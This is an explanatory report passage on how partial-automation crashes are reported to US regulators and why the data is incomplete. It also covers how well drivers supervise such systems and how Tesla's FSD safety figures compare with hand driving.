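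Officials had begun tightening the rules before Luo's crash. On 25 February, the ministry and the recall authority issued a joint notice on driver assistance and remote updates, according to CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*. The crash probably led to faster and stricter enforcement, and a draft mandatory standard for driver assistance followed on 17 September.

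In August the two agencies issued a more detailed notice, 市场监管总局、工业和信息化部 (2025), which Caixin Global's *Xiaomi Recalls 117,000 SU7 EVs in China Over Driver Assistance Safety Risks* (2025) describes as a proposal. It would require carmakers to display safety instructions prominently in the car and in its phone app. It would also bar them from sending out updates they had not filed or properly tested, and from using an update to conceal a defect. The ban on concealing defects matters most for cases like this one, because a carmaker can rewrite the software in every similar car overnight, before an investigator can test one.

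## How crashes are reported, and which ones go missing

Nearly everything the public knows about the last seconds of the Anhui crash came from Xiaomi. In the United States, carmakers must report certain crashes to NHTSA under its Standing General Order, and NHTSA publishes the reports. But a carmaker can report only the crashes it knows about. Ford learned of its two fatal BlueCruise crashes from an internet forum and from NTSB investigators.

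### From the car to the public file

An event data recorder saves speed, braking and similar readings from the moments around a crash. US rules do not require cars to have one, but NHTSA estimates that 99.5% of passenger vehicles from the 2021 model year can record such data. The rules list what a recorder must save, but that list does not include whether partial automation was on.

Carmakers can add their own recorders, such as the modules that stored driver monitoring and BlueCruise data in the Fords in San Antonio and Philadelphia. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power had kept the San Antonio car's BlueCruise module from saving anything about the crash, but police video shows the car's hazard lights flashing afterwards. Investigators needed Ford's help to read the modules, and Ford needed a special tool from a supplier. NTSB writes that without Ford's help, neither its own staff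 nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on.

Telematics, the data a car sends to its manufacturer over a wireless connection, could in principle report a crash within minutes. One of Ford's telematics programs sends a running record of BlueCruise use. That record stopped five and a half minutes before the San Antonio crash and included none of the Philadelphia trip. Ford had not designed the program to detect crashes, and the program does not transmit whether the airbags have gone off.

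The cars could also call emergency services through the driver's phone if the owner had turned that feature on. The Philadelphia car made the call, but the crash data it sent to Ford did not include whether BlueCruise was active.

Ford staff found a forum post about the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks after it happened. They learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when the NTSB asked for details because the police could not get information about the system.

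These cases were not unusual for Ford, which filed 35 Level 2 reports between July 2021 and December 2025. Drivers or their representatives were the source of 16. The database lists telematics as the source of only two. One involved a system Ford was still developing, and the driver reported the other crash, according to its description. So there is no clear case in this period of telematics alerting Ford to a reportable crash in a customer's car.

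Once a company knows of a reportable crash, it fills in a form on NHTSA's website. NHTSA removes personal details and anything the company claims is confidential, then adds the report to a file it publishes monthly.

### Which crashes a company has to report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies to crashes on public roads in the United States. A company must report a Level 2 crash if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended, and if at least one of these things happened:

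- someone died
- someone went to hospital for treatment
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other "vulnerable road user"
- an airbag deployed in any of the vehicles involved

The company has five calendar days from when it receives notice of the crash.

The 30-second rule matters because partial automation often switches off just before impact, as Autopilot did in the emergency-scene crashes. The rule would also cover a crash like the one in Anhui, where the driver had taken over before the car hit the barrier. But a car at 70 mph travels about 940 metres in 30 seconds, so a report shows that the system was on shortly before a crash, or that someone had tried to switch it on, but not that the system caused the crash.

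Under the order, a customer's email, a news story or a lawsuit counts as notice of a crash, even if the company has not verified the claim. A company that fails to report can face penalties of up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. But the order does not require companies to equip their cars to detect crashes, so a carmaker with poor telematics has less to report and still complies.

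The order also covers companies that make driver-assistance equipment for other companies' cars. One of them is comma.ai, whose device the Tampa researchers used to record lane keeping. In September 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into comma.ai's openpilot software over five crashes into stopped vehicles, which killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). A carmaker might not know that an owner had fitted such a device, so it makes sense for the order to apply to the device's maker too.

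### The June 2025 changes and the rule on towed cars

The current version of the order took effect on 16 June 2025. For Level 2 systems, it changed the requirements as follows:

| | Before | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment or vulnerable road user | Report in one day, update within ten | Report in five days |
| Airbag deployment only | Report in five days | Report in five days |
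| Towed vehicle only | Report in five days | No report |
| Later updates | Any important new information | New information in nine listed fields |
| Month without a crash | Report saying so | No report |
| Several companies responsible for one crash report | Each reports | Usually one reports |

NHTSA explains why it lengthened the one-day deadline in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, a 2026 request for permission to keep collecting the reports. The one-day deadline had forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. The longer deadline is probably a small loss, since Ford took weeks to learn of its crashes.

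Under NHTSA's current order, a towed vehicle triggers a report only "if the crash involved a subject vehicle equipped with an ADS" (an automated driving system, meaning Level 3 or higher). NHTSA's supporting document confirms that the previous version covered towing for Level 2 and that the current one does not. NTSB's 2026 report, however, still lists towing among the criteria for Level 2, and describes the amendment as putting all five criteria on a five-day deadline.

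This change could remove many wet-road crashes from the records. A car that slides along a barrier may need a tow truck even if no airbag deploys and nobody goes to hospital. None of the loss-of-traction crashes in NHTSA's Autopilot case was fatal. If reported wet-road crashes fell after June 2025, the new rule alone might explain the drop.

### Light, weather and road surface on the form

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, a guide to the public data from June 2025, defines the fields for conditions at the scene:

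| Field | Options, besides "other" and "unknown" |
|---|---|
| Light | Daylight; dawn or dusk; dark with street lights; dark without street lights; dark, street lights unknown |
| Weather | Clear; cloudy; rain; snow; fog or smoke; severe wind |
| Road surface | Dry; wet; snow, slush or ice |
| Road description | Nothing unusual; earlier traffic incident; work zone; missing or degraded markings |

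That guide describes the form before the amendment shortened it. NHTSA still lists surface conditions among the data it publishes.

The reporting form has no option for glare. A company could correctly report a crash like the one at Rimrock as happening at dawn or dusk, in clear weather, on a dry road. Anyone counting crashes in bad weather would then miss it, unless the company had chosen "other" and mentioned the sun.

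The road description has a similar weakness. The form seems to allow only one answer, although the Philadelphia crash happened both in a work zone and behind a broken-down car. Worn or altered lane markings within a work zone are recorded only as "work zone", so the field cannot show how often confusing temporary lines contributed to crashes.

Some entries will be marked "unknown". NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* notes that a company may learn from telematics that an airbag deployed without learning what the road surface was like, and the company does not have to investigate further. Light, weather and road surface are also not among the nine fields that companies must update, so an "unknown" may well remain even after the company learns the answer.

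### Why Tesla files most of the reports

NTSB counted the Level 2 reports that each carmaker had filed from July 2021 to December 2025:

| Carmakers | Reports |
|---|---|
| Nine carmakers | Fewer than 10 each |
| Eight carmakers | 10 to 31 each |
| One carmaker | 60 |
| One carmaker | 99 |
| Tesla | 2,439 |

Tesla's reports made up about 85% of the total, more than its share of cars with partial automation can explain. In a study of nine other large carmakers, 54% of their 2023 model-year vehicles had lane centering, and vehicles with lane centering also have adaptive cruise control. Millions of cars from other companies can therefore use partial automation.

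Tesla probably reports more crashes because it learns of more of them. About 74% of all reports came from telematics (data that cars transmit to the manufacturer), and 95% of those were Tesla's. Complaints and claims supplied about 12% of all reports, and the police, the media and other sources supplied less than 3% each.

These percentages imply a total of roughly 2,870 reports. Removing every report that came from telematics leaves about 415 for Tesla and 325 for all other carmakers, which lowers Tesla's share from 85% to about 56%. Its share without telematics would probably be higher than that, because Tesla would still have heard of some of these crashes from owners. Better detection seems to explain much of the gap, but not all of it. Tesla's customers may also drive more miles with the system on, or crash more often per mile, and the database can't be used to distinguish between these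 possibilities.

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = miles driven with the system on × crashes per mile × share of crashes the company learns of

Two invented carmakers, whose cars have the same number of crashes, illustrate the problem:

| Invented figures | Carmaker A | Carmaker B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes that meet the criteria | 200 | 200 |
| Share the company learns of | 90% | 10% |
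| Reports | 180 | 20 |
| Miles with the system on | 400 million | 100 million |
| Reports per million miles | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 0.5 | 2.0 |

For the same number of crashes, Carmaker A files nine times as many reports as Carmaker B. Even after dividing reports by miles driven, A appears to have more than twice B's crash rate, when its real rate is a quarter of B's. A fair comparison needs both the mileage and the share of crashes each company detects.

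NTSB concludes that the database probably does not reflect the full extent of Level 2 crashes. NHTSA similarly warns on its web page that a manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner contacts it. NHTSA's high-end estimate is about 3,704 Level 2 reports a year from now on, which is more than the total in NTSB's audit and an average of 86 for each of 43 companies. Hardly any of them are close to that average, given that nine carmakers had filed fewer than ten reports in four and a half years.

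### Late and missing reports from Tesla

Tesla's data has gaps too. On 10 October 2025, NHTSA wrote to Tesla about reports the company had filed several months or more after the crashes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) lists well over 100 reports with possible delays. Some may have met the legal deadline, which runs from when a company receives notice of a crash, so NHTSA asked Tesla when it first knew of each one.

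According to the letter, preliminary information pointed to communication problems with modules in some of the cars as one possible cause. NHTSA also understood that some of Tesla's data sources had not been identifying crashes as intended, and that Tesla had started going back through older data. The agency asked for a list of every system outage since August 2021 that might have affected the reports.

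In its letter, NHTSA also asked Tesla why it had not reported a crash that killed four people, which *The Independent* had covered a month earlier. Tesla blamed a drunk driver. The letter does not establish that Tesla had to report the crash. NHTSA also asked what Tesla does when its telematics does not support an allegation in a complaint or lawsuit. An allegation can be enough to require a report under the order's definition of notice.

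One of the reports on the list is also among the seven that helped prompt or extend NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility. In that case, Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes uniformly. NHTSA thought this may have caused under-reporting for parts of the period. A count of nine incidents in glare, fog and dust could therefore be too low even if Tesla's cars had transmitted data on every crash.

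Tesla's answers were due on 21 November 2025. In October 2026 Electrek still described the company as under investigation over its crash reporting.

### What Tesla removes from the public version

A company can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the automation version, whether the car was within its operating conditions, and the crash narrative. NHTSA withholds this information while its chief counsel considers the request.

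Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* finds that Tesla has removed the narrative from 99.9% of its reports. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota remove almost none. Details such as a missed lane line or a low sun often appear in the narrative, so removing it hides much of what the database could show about poor roads and visibility. Tesla says publishing the information would harm it financially. That may be true of some software details, but it is hard to see why it would apply to nearly every narrative when large competitors publish theirs.

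Some details remain public, including the city, month, vehicle model and time. Electrek converts the universal time to local time, compares these details with police and news accounts of fatal crashes, and checks that only one crash that month matches. By mid-October 2026 it had matched nine crashes that the original accounts had not linked to driver assistance.

In Moraine, Ohio, a vehicle hit and killed a motorcyclist at an intersection. News reports called the vehicle "a sedan" and did not identify it as a Tesla. Tesla reported to NHTSA that it was a Model X with driver assistance on. In Mesa, Arizona, a vehicle hit a Tesla that had stopped on a highway at 3 a.m., killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla reported that the car's speed was zero and that driver assistance was verified as engaged, but the public version of the report does not explain why the car had stopped.

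These matches are good evidence that police and news accounts can miss partial automation, but much weaker evidence of what caused the crashes, since the system only had to be on at some point within the 30-second window. Electrek infers from some of the locations that the drivers were using Full Self-Driving rather than Autopilot. That is plausible for a crash at a stop sign, but Tesla withholds the software version, which would settle it.

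### Complaints, police reports and incident databases

NHTSA also learns of crashes from owners' complaints, manufacturers' answers during investigations, and "early warning" reports. Manufacturers file early warning reports every quarter. The reports include a death or injury only if someone has alleged a defect, and they do not show which cars have Level 2 systems.

In the Autopilot investigation that closed in April 2024, NHTSA recorded how it had learned of the 467 relevant crashes:

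| Source | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' complaints | 12 | 2 |
| Tesla | 259 | 11 |
| Early warning reports | 10 | 3 |
| Standing General Order or news media | 421 | 9 |
| **Total without duplicates** | **467** | **13** |

None of the sources included all 13 fatal crashes. Reports under the order and in the media covered 90% of all crashes but missed four of the fatal ones, perhaps because some happened before the order began in 2021. Tesla's submissions included 11 of the 13 fatal crashes but just over half of all crashes.

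Even a crash into a police car may not be included in an investigation right away. NHTSA's 2021 list of emergency-scene crashes did not include a 2020 crash in El Paso, which the agency added later.

Police attend many serious crashes, but they usually depend on the driver to tell them that automation was on. The Philadelphia driver told them, but the Rimrock driver did not. The NTSB can recover far more detail than the police but investigates very few crashes.

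Volunteers also collect cases in the AI Incident Database, which gathers news stories and official documents about harm involving AI systems. It is a convenient way to find documents about a known crash. For example, its entry on a fatal crash in Indiana, in which a Tesla hit a parked fire truck, includes NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2021), the summary that opened the Autopilot investigation. The database is less useful for counting crashes, because it depends largely on what someone has already published, and one document may cover several cases (the NHTSA summary covers eleven).

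### A share of crashes in the dark

The order does not require companies to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars travel, so even a perfect list of crashes would not show whether cars using partial automation have a higher crash rate at night.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 reports all state the light conditions, and that 400 of the crashes happened in darkness. This may sound like a problem with darkness, but it depends on how much of the driving with the system on also happened in darkness. If d is the share of crashes in darkness and m the share of miles, the crash rate in darkness divided by the rate in light is

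[d ÷ (1 − d)] ÷ [m ÷ (1 − m)]

With d fixed at 40%, this gives:

| Invented share of miles in darkness | Crash rate in darkness compared with light |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6 times as high |
| 20% | 2.7 times as high |
| 40% | The same |
| 50% | One third lower |

The same 400 crashes could therefore mean that darkness is very dangerous for these systems or that it is slightly safer than daylight.

Missing entries widen the range further. Suppose 320 crashes are recorded as "dark", 480 as "light" and 200 as "unknown", and 20% of the miles are driven in darkness. The crash rate per mile in darkness is then 1.9 times the rate in light if all the unknown crashes happened in light, and 4.3 times if they all happened in darkness. Leaving out the unknown crashes gives 2.7, which assumes they are split between dark and light in the same proportion as the rest.

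Comparing crash rates by day and night requires the number of miles driven with the system on in each lighting condition. Total mileage is a poor substitute because people may use lane centering more on long night journeys, or avoid it in the dark, as some of the engineers who build these systems do. Even with the right mileage, the comparison would not show whether the automation or the darkness was responsible, because people driving by hand may also crash more often at night.

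Because there are no official mileage figures, the best-known safety statistics come from the manufacturers. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey wrote that Tesla appeared to have promoted Full Self-Driving with misleading and incomplete statistics (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Citing a Reuters investigation, he said that this exposed dangerous gaps in the data NHTSA collects. NHTSA could close one gap by routinely asking manufacturers for mileage.

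### Recorder rules in Europe and the United States

The European Union requires more from the recorders in its cars. The comparison below follows NTSB's account:

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Recorder | Optional, but almost universal | Required in new models since July 2022 and in all new passenger cars since July 2024 |
| Whether driver assistance was on | Not required | Required for all safety and accident-avoidance systems |
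| Recording before the crash | 20 seconds under a 2024 rule, up from 5 | 30 seconds |
| Automatic emergency call | Optional | Required since 2018 |

The European rules cover functions such as adaptive cruise control and automatic lane steering, though they do not mention partial automation by name. Records made under these rules should therefore show whether both functions were on.

The longer US recording would still help investigators, because twenty seconds would cover the whole time the San Antonio driver could have seen the stopped Honda, with readings ten times a second instead of twice. But investigators might be unable to tell whether BlueCruise was on, even if the recorder met the new US rule.

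A recorder also preserves evidence for someone who already knows about the crash and can read the data, but it does not alert a carmaker or regulator. In 2026 NTSB therefore made separate recommendations to NHTSA on detection and recording. It asked for new Level 2 cars to have telematics that notify the manufacturer of any crash meeting the order's criteria. It also asked NHTSA to require recorders to save whether each system was available and engaged, what alerts the driver received, and any faults.

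Telematics notification seems the more important of the two for the public database. With it, Ford could have learned of both fatal crashes almost at once. It would still miss some crashes, such as those that destroy the car's antenna or happen where there is no signal.

NTSB had been asking for better data since 2017, after its investigation of a fatal Autopilot crash in Williston, Florida. It classed the government's response as unacceptable in 2020. The Department of Transportation and NHTSA later planned a first step toward adding automation data to the recorder rules, but NHTSA dropped the plan in 2025. NTSB closed its old recommendations in 2026 and replaced them with the new ones. The two new recommendations on data leave out an earlier request that NHTSA make manufacturers report the miles driven with automation on.

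### How long the order will last

The current order took effect on 24 April 2025 and expires after three years unless NHTSA extends it. NHTSA also needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to collect the information, and the last approval was for three years from March 2023. NHTSA announced its request for another three years on 4 March 2026 and received 14 comments, most of which supported an extension but asked for changes. It decided to keep the order unchanged and published a second notice on 26 May. NHTSA was still publishing new reports that autumn, since Electrek found one of its nine cases in a later release after noticing that it was missing.

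NHTSA had earlier planned to replace the order with a permanent rule. According to Honigman, a law firm, the proposal would have required companies to report their fleet sizes and miles travelled, and might have required them to report more types of crashes. As of December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have published the proposal.

For now, NHTSA has to request mileage one investigation at a time, as it did from Tesla in 2024 and Ford in 2025.

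## How well people supervise a car that steers itself

Carmakers must report certain crashes, but nobody has to report when a driver notices and corrects the system's mistake. To study those corrections, researchers have put cameras in cars, staged failures on test tracks and compared cars sold with and without partial automation. Drivers tend to do other things more often when the system is on. They have also taken over from it thousands of times without crashing. It is still unclear whether people crash less with the system than without it.

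### A month with the system

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two studies that IIHS ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In one, 29 volunteers each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. On highways, they ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the car's Pilot Assist on than off. This was true of people who used the system a lot and of those who hardly used it.

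Volvo's software changed twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. In the first two groups, drivers were more likely to be distracted with the system on in the second half of the month. The last group had better lane centering and revised attention reminders. Its drivers did not become more distracted over the month, but they were distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. IIHS had also begun recruiting only people who drove a lot on highways, so the effect of the new software is hard to separate from the change in drivers.

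In the other study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, including about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. The car gave them 3,858 attention warnings, roughly one every three miles. In about half of these warnings, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it hard enough for the sensor to detect.

From the first week to the fourth, first-stage reminders rose by 26% per 1,000 miles, while warnings that escalated fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how to stop an alert quickly, so the fall in escalated warnings does not show that they had become more attentive. Around the warnings, cameras recorded them looking away from the road more, doing other things more and having both hands off the wheel more. The sample is small, and one person accounted for 12 of the 16 times that Autopilot locked a driver out.

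Earlier studies had similar findings. *Many U.S. drivers treat partially automated cars as self-driving* (Reuters, 2022) describes an IIHS survey in which regular users said they were more likely to eat or text with the system on. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) cites several road studies in which drivers looked away more often and for longer.

Drivers can be more distracted without crashing more often, because they may wait for an empty, straight road before doing something else, such as eating. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) used data from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test cars, in which the length of drivers' glances into the car varied with speed and lane centering. This fits the idea that people adjust their attention to how much supervision they think the car needs. But they can misjudge this, particularly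 when the system gives no sign of failing.

People driving by hand are also distracted more often than police reports suggest. IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) used data from safe-driving apps. Drivers had used their phones in the 30 seconds before 7% of single-vehicle crashes and 8% of two-vehicle crashes, but police recorded phone use in less than 1%. Comparing camera data from an automated car with police reports on ordinary crashes would therefore make automation look worse than it is.

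Small design choices may also affect how well drivers supervise. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 owners. Ford and Nissan systems stay on when a driver adjusts the steering within the lane, while General Motors and Tesla systems stop centering the car. Drivers whose systems stay on were 40% to 48% less likely to let go of the wheel, according to Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation*. This supports NHTSA's complaint that Autopilot discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving, though the survey relied on owners' accounts of their own behaviour, and hands on the wheel are weak evidence of attention.

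### Why a mostly reliable system is hard to watch

Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, wanted to know why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. He had people spend two hours watching a pointer that moved around a blank dial in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump. They missed more of the double jumps after the first half hour. Watching lane centering on an empty motorway is a similar task, except that the event the driver is watching for may not happen for months.

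People check a machine less after they have seen it work reliably. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers do two tasks by hand in a simulated cockpit while an automated system monitored the engines. The volunteers caught far fewer of the system's failures when it was consistently reliable than when its reliability kept changing. They did well when monitoring the system was their only task. Drivers have a competing task when they use a phone or a navigation screen.

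Trust seems to have a similar effect on drivers. In the simulator study *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), drivers who trusted the automation more gave less attention to monitoring.

Better automation can therefore make supervision worse. If the car mishandles f hazards per mile and the driver catches a share s of them, the number that neither handles is

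uncaught failures per mile = f × (1 − s)

Some invented figures show how the two can pull against each other:

| | Hazards the car mishandles | Share the driver misses | Uncaught failures per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 1 per 10,000 miles | 0.1% | 10 |
| Better system, same attention | 1 per 100,000 miles | 0.1% | 1 |
| Better system, less attention | 1 per 100,000 miles | 2% | 20 |

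A tenfold improvement in the car helps unless drivers become more than ten times as likely to miss a failure. Going from missing one failure in a thousand to missing one in fifty, a twentyfold increase, would outweigh the improvement. Whether real drivers change that much is an open question, because it is very hard to measure how often they miss failures in ordinary driving.

### Taking over with and without an alert

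In much of the research on takeovers, an alert prompts the driver to take over. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) summarises this research. A review of 129 studies found that response times depend on how much time the driver has, how urgent the situation is, the kind of alert and what else the driver is doing. In one study of non-urgent takeovers, drivers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The slow drivers matter most, and an average would not show how long they took.

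A partially automated car may not alert its driver to a hazard. Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested how drivers respond in this situation, using a track and cars that drove almost perfectly for about half an hour. The vehicle ahead then changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automation did not respond. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

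The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The drivers who crashed apparently expected the car to deal with the object. People may be more trusting on a test track than on a motorway, so 28% is a poor guide to real roads. But the result helps explain how the Autopilot drivers at emergency scenes could have their hands on the wheel and still not react.

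Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 clips of takeovers on real roads, from 364 drivers in 99 car models. Each clip covers ten seconds before and after the system switched off. The carmaker's own system was driving in about two thirds of the clips, and openpilot, the hobbyist software, in the rest. The sample probably includes many enthusiasts, since some of the drives came from volunteers who had fitted the recording equipment to their own cars.

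The researchers then excluded planned manoeuvres such as turns and lane changes, which left 6,206 takeovers. In 65.6% of those that involved braking or steering, the driver started to act before the system switched off. The typical lead was only 0.08 seconds, so this figure mostly reflects drivers switching the system off by pressing the brake.

Time to collision is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of those cases, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five.

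A time to collision that keeps falling after the driver brakes is less alarming than it sounds. If the vehicle ahead holds its speed, a driver with gap d and closing speed c needs to brake at c² ÷ (2d) to avoid a collision. Time to collision starts to rise only when braking exceeds c² ÷ d, which is twice as hard. For a gap of 40 metres and a closing speed of 10 m/s, these thresholds are 1.25 and 2.5 m/s², so braking at 2 m/s² is enough to prevent a crash, although the time to collision falls at first.

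Some takeovers were still close calls. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical cases, of which 323 involved closing rapidly on a vehicle in the same lane. In 40% of those, the time to collision fell below two seconds after the driver took over.

### Little evidence from dark and wet roads

These studies provide little evidence about how well people supervise at night, in rain or on roads with worn lane markings. IIHS's account of its Volvo and Tesla studies does not break the results down by light or weather. Wang and Zhou sort their critical cases by traffic situation, though they cite a 2024 simulator study by Lin and Chen on urgency and visibility in critical takeovers.

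It is hard to judge from daytime driving how well people supervise these systems at night or in other difficult conditions. People may watch more carefully in the rain, or avoid using the system at all. Research that Cicchino cites found that drivers use these systems less on bends, so at least some avoid using them on harder roads. But hazards are rarer on an empty road and harder to recognise in the dark, and tired drivers watch less well. A useful study would record where the same people look by day and by night, with the system on and off.

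### Nissans and BMWs with and without the system

Crash rates offer another way to judge supervision, because they reflect how the car and the driver perform together. In December 2019, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which is affiliated with IIHS, reported early evidence that Nissan's ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes, and called for more research into how it did so (HLDI, 2019). But in its 2021 update, HLDI reported that Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and that adding partial automation brought no further reduction.

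Insurance claims do not show what kind of road a car was on or, as IIHS notes, whether the system was switched on. Cicchino, an IIHS researcher, therefore used police-reported crashes in 17 states from 2013 to 2022. She compared cars with partial automation to similar cars with only the crash-avoidance features, adjusting for state, model year and the driver's age and sex.

She also looked at roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Nissan's lane centering works there only behind another vehicle, and drivers seldom use it on such roads. If the system were preventing the crashes, the benefit should largely disappear:

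| Crash rate with partial automation | Motorways and similar roads | Roads up to 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, hitting the vehicle ahead | 26% lower (0 to 45%) | 43% lower (20 to 59%) |
| Nissan, leaving the lane | 25% lower (0 to 44%) | 31% lower (7 to 49%) |
| BMW, leaving the lane | 11% lower (32% lower to 17% higher) | No significant difference |

The figures in brackets are 95% intervals. The Nissans with partial automation did at least as well on slow roads, where the system was probably off, so something else must explain at least part of their advantage.

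Headlights are one possible explanation, because Rogues came with headlights that IIHS rated anywhere from poor to acceptable, and Cicchino could not tell which headlights each car had. She therefore separated lane-departure crashes in daylight from those in darkness, dawn or dusk, since better headlights should make little difference by day. The Nissans' advantage on fast roads was larger in the dark, at 43%, with an interval from 6% to 65%.

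Lane centering could in principle help more at night, when drivers are sleepier and cameras detect dry lane lines more easily. But the advantage also appeared on slow roads, so better headlights or more careful owners seem at least as likely to explain it. For the BMWs, Cicchino could adjust for automatic high beams and headlights that turn with the road, but not for the basic headlights. She found no significant difference either by day or in the dark.

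How often people use the system also limits what it can do. If it is on for a share u of the miles and changes the crash rate in those miles to q times the normal rate, the overall rate becomes

R = 1 − u + uq

In one field study, Volvo drivers had the system on for an average of 8% to 20% of their motorway miles. At 20%, even a system that prevented every crash while it was on would lower the overall crash rate by only 20%. The system could not then explain all of the Nissans' 25% reduction, although Nissan drivers may have used theirs more and the estimate is imprecise.

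Cicchino's study could have missed a real benefit because she knew how far the cars had gone but not on which roads. If people who bought partial automation did more of their driving on motorways, their cars would seem safer than they were on slow roads and less safe than they were on fast ones. Her conclusion that there is "no convincing evidence" of a safety benefit is fair, but it does not rule one out, and these were early systems from the 2013 to 2019 model years.

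### Tesla's crash figures

Tesla reports on its safety page one major collision per 5.3 million miles driven with FSD, according to The Next Web. It puts the average US driver's rate at one per 660,000 miles, about eight times as high.

Reuters (2026) examined Tesla's method with the help of 11 traffic-safety researchers. The most serious problem was that Tesla counted only crashes that set off an airbag in its own cars, but compared them with all US crashes in which a vehicle needed a tow truck. A statistician at the University of Michigan recalculated an earlier "10 times" claim using airbag crashes for both groups, and the factor fell to about three.

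The remaining factor of three isn't a fair measure either. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8, and newer cars of any make have more crash-avoidance features. These features seem to help, as Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026) reports that they reduced insurance claims for Mazdas, and reduced them further as Mazda combined and updated the features. People also use FSD mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile.

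Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions. But it has published a better comparison in Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of figures supporting its application for European approval. This compares FSD with Teslas that people drove by hand with the crash-avoidance features on, counts the same kind of crash for both and separates four types of road. The figures are for North America from January to October 2025:

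| Road | Airbag crashes per million miles, FSD | By hand | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% lower |
| Arterial | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% lower |
| Urban collector | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% lower |
| Local | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% lower |

Across all roads, the rate was 61% lower with FSD than in hand-driven cars. If FSD had been used on the same mix of roads as the hand-driven cars, and its rate on each type of road had stayed the same, it would have been 48% lower. Road type therefore explains a modest part of the gap.

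These numbers are much harder to dismiss than the factor of eight. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman called Tesla's November 2025 safety report "marketing puffery", but the later tables account for crash definition and road type, and partly for car age. The FSD group includes only cars with Tesla's newer computer, while the hand-driven group is broader, so some difference in age probably remains.

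Tesla says that its comparison does not control for light, weather, road surface or traffic, and that readers should not treat it as proof of cause. Drivers may switch FSD on when the road is easy. Suppose crashes are four times as common in difficult conditions, whoever is driving. That could explain the whole highway gap if 38% of hand-driven miles were difficult but only 6% of FSD miles were. Light and weather alone seem unlikely to create such a large imbalance, but a smaller one could explain part of the gap.

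Tesla also counts a crash as an FSD crash only if the system was on in the last five seconds before impact, while NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes control six seconds before impact to escape a situation that FSD created, Tesla counts the crash as hand-driven. Senator Markey's office adds that a crash can destroy the equipment that would report it. Such missing reports affect comparisons with the national average more than comparisons with hand-driven Teslas, which lose data in the same way.

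The reduction in collisions that Tesla reported for FSD in Europe shrank as the mileage grew, from 5.2 times fewer after 65 million kilometres to 4.1 times fewer after 102 million, according to EVWire. These figures also compare FSD with hand-driven Teslas that had their safety features on, according to zecar.

*Article 39* also presents weaker evidence that drivers stay attentive. Tesla reports that only 0.6% of FSD lane changes came within seven seconds after an alert to look at the road. But the San Antonio driver spent four of his last five seconds looking at a screen without getting a new alert. Tesla also reports that drivers using FSD checked their surroundings slightly more often than drivers steering by hand before moving left (92% against 91%), and clearly more often before moving right (92% against 81%). But the drivers were in Tesla's European engineering cars, and a look at the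 car's screen counted as a check.

### The failures that drivers catch

Low crash rates could mean that the automation rarely fails, or that drivers are good at catching its failures. With FSD on, Teslas had one airbag crash per 8.5 million highway miles. Drivers prevented about 99.9% of these crashes if the cars would have had one every 10,000 miles with nobody watching, but 88% if they would have had one every million miles.

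Wang and Zhou's recordings are good evidence that drivers sometimes catch the software's mistakes. In 97 of the 323 cases where the gap ahead closed rapidly, the video showed a vehicle ahead that the recorded data omitted, registered late or described incorrectly. The cause of these errors is uncertain, but the cases are plausible examples of a person seeing what the software missed.

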